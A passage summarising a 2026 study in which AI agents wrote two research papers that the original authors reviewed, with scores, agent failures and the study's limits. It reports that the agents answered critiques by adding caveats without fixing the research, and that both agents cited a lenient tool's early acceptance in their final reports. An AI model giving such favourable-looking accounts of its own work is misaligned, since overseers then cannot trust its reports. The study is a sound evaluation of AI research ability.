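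### Expert review of complete research papers

Expert readers are even more important for research papers than for ordinary answers, because a paper can have working code, hundreds of experiments and a full bibliography without answering its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write two papers and gave the papers to people who knew the questions thoroughly.

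AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model expects. This was a strict test on new tasks because the agents couldn't have found the researchers' results online or learned them in training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

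| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering for the research. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran the experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who also found a few minor results interesting.

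The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement. The agent studying tables tried several signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents began with ambitious ideas and dropped them after small, weak experiments. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their money for the model.

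AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and these results therefore don't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research.

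Ordinary peer review is a weaker form of the expert test. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted, much as it could with private model versions on the Arena.

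The study has limits. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. The study also didn't control for style, and both reviewers complained about the writing, though their objections to the experiments don't depend on it. It covered only two questions, although a run on one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software reproduced nearly all the failures.

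The study also did not include a human researcher with the same six days, while the original authors had worked on their questions for months. More time might not have helped the agents, since they left much of their budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.
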